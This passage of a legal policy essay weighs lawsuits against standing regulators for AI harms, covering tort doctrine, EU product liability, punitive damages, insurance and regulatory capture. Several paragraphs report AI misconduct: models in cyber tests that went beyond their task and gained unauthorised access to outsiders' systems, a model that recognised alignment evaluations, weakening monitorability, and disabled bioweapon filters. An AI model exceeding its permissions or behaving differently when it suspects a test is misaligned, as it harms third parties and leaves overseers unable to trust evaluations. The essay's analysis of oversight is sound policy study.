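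One court did act before further harm. A woman told a California judge that she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. After an emergency hearing, described in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI had to keep the man's account locked for about three weeks, until the next hearing. The order was possible because the woman could identify the man and his account, so people who might one day be harmed by an unknown person's misuse of a model cannot ask for a similar order.

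State governments can sue without an injured client. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes another suit. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without foundation that its products were safe. Their complaints also mention rogue agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa has a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

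A state that sues for deception under consumer protection law usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's injury, which is the hardest step in many private suits. But a deception claim concerns what a company told its customers, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its models any safer.

### The case for leaving the common law alone

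Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would still doubt that legislatures should step in. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that general principles of tort, contract and criminal law are as ready for AI as they were for earlier inventions. He says new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and he traces this pattern from the printing press through novels, comic books and video games. He recommends that legal change be "rare, modest, and general".

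Dickinson's main argument is that legislators who write rules for a new technology have to guess where it is going, and the rules may lock in early designs or suit the largest companies. Mississippi, for example, required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, and the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. In Dickinson's view, judges make smaller mistakes because they decide one dispute at a time, based on events that have already happened, without having to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost.

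The chatbot cases support part of this. Garcia's suit against Character.AI relied on ordinary tort doctrines, not an AI statute, and survived the motions to dismiss. Lawsuits also appear to have changed companies' behaviour without a final judgment. After Garcia sued, Character.AI revised its safety practices and barred children from using its chatbots, although bad publicity may have contributed.

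Dickinson writes that "harm is still harm", but a court hearing a product liability claim must first decide whether the thing that caused the harm is a product, and after two years of litigation, courts have not settled whether ChatGPT is one. Developing the law case by case also requires a series of cases that are each small enough to learn from. Comic books and video games could not do much damage while judges worked out the law. The argument for this gradual approach is weakest for a technology whose first serious accident might be very large, and the historical examples are not much help there.

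### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether users install it or access it through the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so European courts will apply both for some years.

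A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also remains responsible for later defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of needed security updates, within its control.

The rules of proof may matter more, because they address the difficulty of proving what went on inside a model. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court also presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut this presumption.

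The new EU rules do not settle whether harmful words can make a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive likewise excludes information from the meaning of "product". A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a product that delivers information, so European courts will have to decide whether to treat the advice as part of the product or as excluded information. The judge in Florida drew a similar line between a product and the information it delivers.

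The directive also covers only certain losses. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for professional purposes, and for loss of data, unless they used it for professional purposes at all. Companies cannot claim, and purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not count by themselves. Unless a member state chooses otherwise, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a great deal if a model has capabilities that nobody expected.

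A second proposal, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have helped claimants who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The directive would have covered some claims outside product liability, such as those over discrimination. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims still depend on the 27 member states' own rules on fault and proof.

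### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Even with perfect evidence, a court cannot make a company pay for a harm larger than everything it owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, so plaintiffs would not have to prove a breach of duty. Weil would also add punitive damages when a developer causes a harm it can pay for, but its conduct could have caused a much greater one.

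Weil argues that liability should be the main instrument because it doesn't require officials to know which precautions work, the same advantage Shavell saw in it. The developer can choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, including delaying a release, and should expect to pay little if its models really are safe.

Take a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1 trillion dollars of harm that no court could ever collect. The expected harm is 100 million dollars, and ordinary damages charge the developer for almost none of it. Suppose the same model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, meaning a smaller accident of the same kind that does end in a successful suit. For the developer to expect to pay 100 million, the near miss has to carry

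100 million ÷ 1/100 = 10 billion dollars

in punitive damages, on top of compensation for the actual victims. Changing either probability changes the award a great deal.

| Chance of the 1 trillion dollar harm | Expected harm | Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 100 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10 | 1 billion |
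| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 trillion |

The calculation assumes that every near miss leads to a successful suit. If only half do, the figures in the last column double.

A jury would struggle to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe from one accident and the testimony of two sets of experts. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Informed people also disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38 percent. An award based on the first figure would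 be about eight times as large as one based on the second. Estimates for a single model and a single failure would probably differ even more.

Weil could fairly answer that the present system already uses an estimate of zero, and that a rough charge is better than none. A regulator deciding how much safety to require lacks the same information. But a regulator can adjust a requirement it got wrong, while a jury's verdict may bankrupt a company.

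The near miss also has to resemble the catastrophe. Suppose a developer finds a cheap fix that halves the chance of a near miss, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but doesn't change the chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe. The fix saves the developer 50 million in expected punitive damages. A different precaution might halve the chance of the catastrophe and do nothing about near misses. It would be worth 50 million to society but save the developer nothing in punitive damages. The incentive works only if the same precautions reduce both risks, which seems plausible for an agent that keeps escaping its restrictions on a small scale, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage.

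American law would have to change as well. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would impose them even without malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $50 million of harm, a punitive award of $10 billion would be 200 times the compensation. Courts have sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, but Weil's proposal would require them to do so on a much larger scale.

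### Who could pay 10 billion dollars?

A few frontier developers could pay such an award. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about 100 billion dollars in 2024. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle authors' copyright claims, less than a sixth of the award in the example. If a developer could pay only 1 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of having to do so would cost it an expected 10 million, a tenth of what deterrence requires. The scheme would therefore put more pressure on a rich company than on a poor one with an equally dangerous model.

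Insurance does not close this gap. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to 300 million dollars for emerging AI risks, although another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even 300 million dollars is 3 percent of 10 billion. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that build models. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

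Ordinary business policies have also become less certain to cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a firm that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer similar exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. Because insurers can choose whether to apply these exclusions, their introduction does not show how many customers have lost cover. Specialist insurers, meanwhile, have begun to offer cover for AI. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced policies of up to 50 million dollars for AI agents. That might cover a business's losses from an agent's expensive mistake, but it would not cover a catastrophe.

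Insurers can absorb one very large claim more easily than thousands of claims at once. A fault in a widely used model could injure many customers on the same day, and insurers' usual method of spreading risk across unrelated policyholders would then fail. California, New York and some other states also do not let insurers pay punitive damages, which are Weil's main device. Developers there would have to pay them from their own assets unless those states changed their rules.

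### Which harms lawsuits can handle

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), defend a more modest role for lawsuits. They think tort law can give developers a reason to take care and can respond to risks that legislators did not foresee, but that the largest risks also require regulation. The cases since then fit that view, because the difficulties vary so much between kinds of harm.

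| Harm | Who could sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes or exposes a company's data | The company | The contract may limit liability |
| A chatbot contributes to a user's death | The family, often with a record of the chats | Causation, speech and the product question |
| A user plans a shooting with a chatbot's help | The victims | The user's crime comes between developer and harm |
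| Heavy use of chatbots weakens people's critical thinking | Perhaps a state; hardly any individual | Each loss is small and hard to measure |
| An attacker uses a model to start a pandemic | Millions of people | Tracing the model, and the developer's limited assets |
| Developers lose control of a system for good | Possibly nobody | No court may be able to order or collect payment |

Lawsuits work best for harms near the top of the table, where accidents are frequent enough to produce precedents, the victim can find the developer, and money can make up for most of the loss. A death is irreversible too, and damages compensate a family only in a limited sense. But a developer can afford to pay them, so the prospect of paying can influence its next release.

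Private suits don't reach diffuse harms because no single victim loses enough to sue. State attorneys general can help, and their complaints against OpenAI include harm to critical thinking, but a state still has to fit its complaint under a law against deception or unfairness.

Even if developers knew exactly what the law covers, liability would not deter them enough from risking a pandemic, because they could pay for almost none of the harm. A suit over an earlier near miss could restore some deterrence, but only if a near miss had occurred, caused a compensable injury, and come to light in time.

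## When a standing regulator does better than courts

An agency that can act before anyone sues costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Pistor and Xu count its budget for monitors and investigators, firms' compliance spending, and the losses when it stops something useful or misses something harmful. They think an agency is worth this expense if two conditions hold. The acts it polices must threaten large externalities, meaning harm to people outside the firm or transaction that causes it. Lawmakers must also be able to standardise those acts, meaning describe them in general terms well enough for one rule to cover many cases at reasonable cost.

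Small, contained harms can be left to courts, as with directors' duties. Standardisation matters because it creates economies of scale in oversight. To take invented figures, suppose that working out which practices are dangerous costs 500 and checking one firm against the resulting rule costs 2. With 1,000 similar firms, oversight costs 2,500, or 2.5 per firm. If the firms differ so much that the agency must repeat the whole inquiry for each one, oversight costs 502 per firm. An agency that prevents an expected harm of 10 per firm is therefore worth its cost only when the firms are similar.

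The two conditions produce four cases:

| | Lawmakers can standardise the risky acts | Lawmakers cannot yet standardise them |
|---|---|---|
| **Small externalities** | The legislature writes the rule in advance, or courts develop it; courts enforce it | The legislature states a broad duty; courts decide what it covers and enforce it |
| **Large externalities** | A regulator makes the rules and enforces them | Courts apply a broad liability rule, usually too late, unless a regulator has discretion to step in |

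### Company directors and drug makers

Directors owe their shareholders a fiduciary duty, a broad obligation to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. American state legislatures have described some typical conflicts of interest and left the rest to judges. Even Delaware's provision on deals in which a director has a personal stake depends partly on whether the deal was "fair", a word courts must also interpret. No legislature tried to put a regulator in charge of this area.

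Pistor and Xu argue that a regulator is usually poorly suited to policing disloyal managers. Managers make too many kinds of decision for anyone to list the disloyal ones without also forbidding a lot of ordinary business. An agency would have to watch each company continuously and would end up second-guessing its management. Even courts avoid doing that, and under the business judgment rule they review managers' decisions only in exceptional cases. The losses also fall mostly on one company's shareholders. Pistor and Xu allow for exceptions when a company is large enough to disrupt the whole market, as Enron was.

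Pistor and Xu contrast this with medicines, nuclear power plants and aviation, where an accident may be unlikely but could kill many people. Agencies oversee all three. But they also write that the dangerous acts in these industries are "difficult to specify ex ante". A medicine can hurt people because of a mistake in the basic research, in how a trial was designed or interpreted, or in the factory, and the cause may become clear only as warning signs accumulate. That description fits the bottom right of the table, although Pistor and Xu present these industries as clear cases for a regulator.

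The likely explanation is that drug regulators standardised how manufacturers show that a medicine is safe, rather than defining each harmful act. They have no list of every way to make a bad medicine, but they require every manufacturer to run trials of a recognised kind, submit the results and let inspectors into the factory. Aviation authorities certify aircraft designs in a similar way. One procedure can therefore cover thousands of products, even though each could fail differently. Standardising the procedure is easier than standardising harmful acts, but it still requires agreement on what counts as good evidence of safety.

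### When nobody can yet describe the danger

Pistor and Xu expect under-enforcement to be worst where externalities are large and lawmakers do not yet know which acts typically cause them. A broad liability rule would leave the details to courts, which supply them only after harm has occurred.

Their solution is to give a regulator discretion to extend its control once enough evidence justifies it. They cite section 19 of the US Securities Act of 1933, which lets the Securities and Exchange Commission write, change and withdraw whatever rules it needs to put the act into effect. The Commission can therefore respond to a new way of cheating investors without waiting for Congress.

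This weakens their second condition. An agency can use such a power only if the power exists before anyone has standardised the new danger, so standardisation can't be a strict requirement for creating it. Pistor and Xu are inconsistent about how strict the condition is. In their abstract, regulators are superior when "actions can be standardized", but later it is enough that "at least some" can be. In summing up who should hold residual lawmaking power, they list standardisation among the deciding factors, but their stated condition for regulators is only that change makes legislation too costly and court rulings too late.

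A better defence of a standing regulator is that society pays for it to be ready. Suppose an agency costs 20 a year, and evidence will eventually show that some practice causes an expected harm of 200 a year. An existing agency could ban the practice in six months, while a legislature starting from nothing would need three years. Having the agency ready prevents two and a half years of harm, worth 500, so it pays for itself if the evidence turns up within 25 years. If the harm is only 20 a year, the evidence has to turn up within two and a half years. The argument for a discretionary regulator therefore depends heavily on the size of the externality, and the ability to standardise determines how much the agency can do at first.

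The Securities Act also gave its regulator standard requirements to start from. Companies selling securities to the public had to register them and disclose specified information, and Section 19 allowed the regulator to expand the rules from there. An agency with wide discretion but no such core requirements would have little to enforce. It would also heighten the worry, which Pistor and Xu share, about one body both making and enforcing the law.

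### Who would know enough about AI?

Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) compares legislatures, agencies and courts as overseers of AI. Scherer thinks legislatures should decide questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear and whether police or soldiers may ever hand a decision to a machine. But legislators have little time to learn a technical field. After the 2012 elections, one party's campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls.

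Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case but worse at judging a technology, because a trial focuses on the feature that failed and each side can hire an expert who supports its position. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose cases that will pay, which may not be the ones that would prevent the most harm.

Scherer prefers agencies to courts for technical decisions because an agency can hire specialists and investigate on its own initiative. But he doubts that these advantages fully hold in a new field. At first, the only people who understand the risks may be those building the technology, and companies can outbid the government for them. Experts on today's AI may also misjudge the next generation of systems. In the United States, a federal rule has to go through a regulatory analysis, White House review and public comment. By then, the product may have done its harm or become obsolete.

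The doubt about expertise looks weaker than it did in 2016. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A government can evidently recruit people able to examine these models. However, AISI is not a regulator, and its experience is little evidence of how fast an agency could turn findings into binding rules.

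Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could recover the full loss from any of them. If everyone responsible for a certified system was insolvent, the agency would pay from a fund.

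That design suits harms that a company can pay for. A developer could not pay for a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, so strict liability would put little extra pressure on it, and the fund would compensate victims without deterring anyone. Scherer's agency could write rules but could not stop an uncertified release, and the power to do so is the part of proactive enforcement that matters most when the harm is irreversible.

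### Principles now, rules later

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models need stronger oversight in advance because waiting for harm is especially risky. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people can use it, and a model can spread quickly if someone steals or publishes it. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that would let governments see what developers were doing, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. Registration and reporting do not depend on knowing which acts are dangerous, so a government can introduce them while the standards are still in dispute.

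*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses standardisation more directly. A principle might require frontier systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. The choice between them is Kaplow's choice between rules and standards, with the added worry that rules encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. More of the requirements would become rules over time.

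In Pistor and Xu's terms, this starts with Type I incomplete law and moves towards Type II. A court could fill in the principle too, but only after an injury. A supervisor can see what several developers do, tell one that its practice falls short, and turn the best practice into a rule for all of them.

A lapse at Anthropic shows how a regulator could turn a broad principle into a specific rule. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A principle of keeping safeguards in place would arguably have covered this. A regulator could then write a rule requiring the filters on every account, including contractors' accounts, with exceptions only by permission. Inspectors could check compliance without settling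 any deep question about AI.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and say more rules might be better if these are wrong. They assume, for example, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have different incentives from the public, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. The missing filters don't contradict these assumptions, but they are a reason to turn principles about basic precautions into specific rules before long. Schuett and colleagues also thought some requirements could be rules from the start.

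### What a rule could specify today

| Subject | What a rule could require now | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Registration of any model trained with more than a stated amount | Whether that amount still picks out the dangerous models |
| Dangerous capabilities | Named tests before release, with results sent to the regulator | What the results rule out |
| Security | Isolated test systems, live monitoring, filters on every account | Whether these would stop a more capable model or a determined attacker |
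| Incidents | A report by a deadline, and preserved records | What counts as an incident, and how hard to look for one |

A compute threshold is the easiest of these to write, because it is a number. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶ operations, above any system at the time. A threshold identifies which developers to watch, but it measures the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so someone has to keep revising the number, which a regulator can do more easily than a legislature.

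Rules about security can be nearly as definite. Scherer suggested in 2016 that developers might have to test uncertified systems on computers without network connections. Ten years later, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model, the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and revised test designs before resuming most of its work, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

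A ban on network connections would probably have prevented this incident, but it would also have made the test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A good rule would exempt such tests under certain conditions, and an agency could manage that level of detail.

Incident reporting is harder than it looks because a company must first find the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no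 others of similar severity.

The fourth case emerged because an outsider was due to receive the records. A reporting deadline would not have revealed it, because the company did not know about it. This is a small piece of evidence for proactive enforcement, and it suggests that the power to demand records matters at least as much as the duty to report.

### Tests that cannot find the ceiling

It is much harder to show through testing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it completed some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated before. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from these tasks alone, but judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR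 based this judgement partly on the trend in earlier models and on information that Anthropic supplied. The judgement may well be sound, but it does not provide a threshold that could be written into a rule.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims that their developers did not intend, as low. In October, METR's best guess, given by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens with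 each more capable model, and METR's own tests had already failed to find the limits of one model's capabilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had fuller access for a second study, on how far AI was speeding up AI research, but this did not settle such questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it "plausible" that the models had by then crossed an early-warning threshold. Much of the unpublished evidence had several reasonable interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also revised its threshold for automated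 AI research since its previous report. A regulator could have compelled disclosure and published more than METR, whose findings Anthropic had the right to redact, but it would still have faced the same ambiguous evidence.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave have a further weakness, which is that the model may recognise them as tests. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This does not prove that the suspicion made the model behave better, but it does make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's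 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Cars offer a closer comparison, because Volkswagen installed software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions while they ran. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, often by having another model review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it produces. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A rule that required today's monitoring methods could therefore lose much of its value even if every developer kept complying.

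### Five developers instead of a thousand

The two conditions apply to particular kinds of act rather than to whole industries. How a chatbot should talk to a distressed user varies about as much as the decisions of a company director, and the harm usually falls on a few people who can sue, so there is a strong case for leaving that question to courts. But the risk of a pandemic or of losing control of a system, like the risk of a nuclear accident, can still be a large externality when its probability is "low", because the expected harm also depends on how many people would die.

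For those large risks, a regulator could already enforce rules on registration, security, record-keeping and reporting, where both conditions hold. Dangerous-capability tests meet the second condition only in part, because a regulator can require a test but cannot yet specify which result makes a release safe.

Standardisation matters less when there are few firms. In the example at the start of this section, it cut the cost of overseeing 1,000 firms from 502 each to 2.5. With five firms, it cuts the cost only from 502 each to 102. Oversight that prevents an expected harm of 1,000 per firm is worthwhile at any of these costs. Scherer expected large, visible companies to lead AI development, and so far they have. An agency could afford to study each of them separately, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at power plants. The cost of judging companies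 one at a time helps to explain why no agency supervises directors' loyalty, but it is a much weaker objection to supervising AI developers.

Even an agency that supervises closely would need a default for when the evidence remains unclear. Drug regulators keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. Applied strictly to frontier AI, that default could block every new model until somebody invents a test that can rule out serious danger. The opposite default would allow each release unless the agency could prove the danger, and METR's experience suggests that the agency often could not. Choosing between them means deciding how much risk the public should accept, a decision Scherer would leave to the legislature.

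## How regulators fail and what limits the law puts on them

The case for a standing regulator has so far assumed that officials try to serve the public. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can pay subsidies, keep newcomers out of a market, hold back rival products and fix prices. Companies want these favours and can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. The result is the regulatory capture that Pistor and Xu set aside.

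Customers rarely fight rules that favor companies at their expense, because each customer has so little at stake. Suppose a rule moves 100 million dollars a year from 50 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses two dollars and has no reason to find out about it, while each company gains 20 million and can afford full-time lobbyists to defend the rule.

Stigler took some of his evidence from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways had less to fear from road competition. His theory fits less well with the clean air and workplace safety laws of 1970, which Congress passed despite objections from many of the companies they covered.

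Capture is a particular worry for frontier AI because it has so few developers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, oversees more than 3,200 firms, while a similar body for AI might begin with a handful, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out. A regulator can study five developers one by one, but five developers can also easily agree on what they want from the regulator. They may want strict rules, because if every release required tests costing 100 million dollars, the largest companies could pay and a promising newcomer might not.

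Developers can also gain influence over regulators through hiring. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. An official who earns a fraction of that and hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Which is easier to corrupt, a court or an agency?

Companies can corrupt courts too. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), asked why the United States moved from private lawsuits towards regulation between 1887 and 1917. They argued that large companies had become able to overpower the courts, by bribing or intimidating judges and juries or by hiring much better lawyers. In their model, a company can subvert any enforcer at a price, and does so whenever the penalty would exceed that price.

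This can favour a regulator, as in the earlier example of a precaution that costs 30 and removes a 5 percent chance of a harm of 1,000. An honest court charges 1,000 after an accident, so skipping the precaution costs the company an expected 50, more than the precaution itself. A regulator who always inspects can also make skipping it more expensive than taking it, with a fine of only 40. The table shows what skipping the precaution costs once the company can pay to escape the penalty.

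| Price of subverting the enforcer | Expected cost under liability | Cost under regulation | Who gets the company to spend 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | Neither |
| 200 | 10 | 40 | Only the regulator |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | Both |

A penalty can't usefully exceed what a company would have to spend to subvert enforcement, just as it can't usefully exceed the company's assets. Courts impose penalties only after rare accidents, so the penalties have to be large, and a large penalty is worth a large bribe to avoid. A regulator can impose small penalties often, which gives companies less reason to offer large bribes. If subversion costs very little, a society may do best to have neither system and save the money. Lawsuits work when subversion is very expensive, and the society then doesn't have to pay for inspectors.

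The table assumes that courts and regulators are equally hard to subvert. In practice a company may deal with its regulator every week but with a particular judge only once, so it has more time to win the regulator over. The regulator's advantage also depends on penalties being small. The power to hold back a new model matters most for preventing irreversible harm, but it also gives developers the strongest reason to corrupt the regulator. Such an order could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, and the developer would pay a great deal to have it lifted.

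### Would abolishing a captured agency make things worse?

Pistor and Xu answer the capture objection by arguing that abolishing a captured regulator would bring back under-enforcement. This argument holds only if the legislature created the agency to fill a gap in enforcement and the agency still fills part of it.

The US Civil Aeronautics Board is a counterexample. From 1938 it controlled airline routes and fares, and in forty years it never licensed a new major national airline. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, the board closed at the end of 1984, and average inflation-adjusted fares fell. But Congress kept a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, in charge of safety, and nobody influential wanted to leave plane crashes to the courts alone.

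The airline case suggests applying Pistor and Xu's test to each power rather than to a whole agency. A power to decide who may train large models resembles the board's control of routes, while a power to inspect safeguards resembles the safety agency's work. But a licensing scheme can combine the two, and a developer that wants to keep rivals out will argue for it on safety grounds.

Pistor and Xu's later paper, *Beyond Law Enforcement* (2004), makes their answer harder to accept. It compared the new stock markets of Russia and China and concluded that regulators fail when they lack reliable information about companies. Very incomplete law and poor information also give officials "ample room for discretion, which can be easily misused", so setting up a conventional agency can widen the scope for corruption. If so, incomplete law both creates the need for a regulator and makes the regulator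 easier to corrupt, which makes capture difficult to treat as a secondary problem.

Russia had a securities commission by 1994, and both the commission and the courts were quite active, but shares in most of the companies that Russia privatised in the early 1990s never traded. China gave regions and ministries quotas for raising money on the stock market and let them choose the companies. Regions and ministries that chose badly had to bail out the failures and received smaller quotas later. China ended up with many more listed companies than Russia, although Pistor and Xu do not claim to have ruled out other explanations.

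An AI regulator would also get much of its information from the companies it supervised, which do not fully know what their models can do. China's remedy would be hard to copy, because a ministry can bail out a failed manufacturer, but no official who wrongly approved a model could cover the losses if it helped cause a pandemic.

### Mistakes by honest regulators

Even uncaptured officials make mistakes. Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 products at a cost of 2,000. Each harmless product is worth 50 to society, and each dangerous one would cause 1,000 in harm. The agency catches 80 percent of the dangerous products and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the harmless ones.

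If 50 of the products are dangerous, the agency prevents 40,000 in harm and blocks harmless products worth 4,750, so society gains 33,250 after paying 2,000 for the reviews. If only five are dangerous, the agency prevents 4,000 in harm and blocks harmless products worth 4,975, so society loses 2,975 after paying for the reviews, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. Nobody knows what share of future AI models will be dangerous, so the case for reviewing them rests mainly on how much harm a single missed one could do.

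Fear of blame makes officials lean towards caution. People injured by an approved product can blame the agency, while people who would have benefited from a blocked product usually never hear of it. Critics have long said this makes American drug regulators too cautious. Capture by existing companies can make an agency more lenient towards those companies' products and stricter towards a newcomer's.

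Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), looked at how such failures could arise under four popular proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A measure may not fit the harm it is meant to address. For example, a licence for the largest models would do little about a small hiring program that discriminates. Goals may also conflict. A company may need data on people's race to check a system for racial bias, but privacy rules may discourage it from collecting it.

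Guha and colleagues also doubted that the government had the staff or the agreed technical standards to make these schemes work. The UK AI Security Institute's recruitment has weakened the doubt about staff, but not the doubt about standards.

### What Congress may hand to an agency

Even an honest and competent American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it and the Constitution allows. Mark and Scher's (2025) first principle of administrative law for AI is that an agency's authority must come from Congress. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court has long let agencies write binding rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them.

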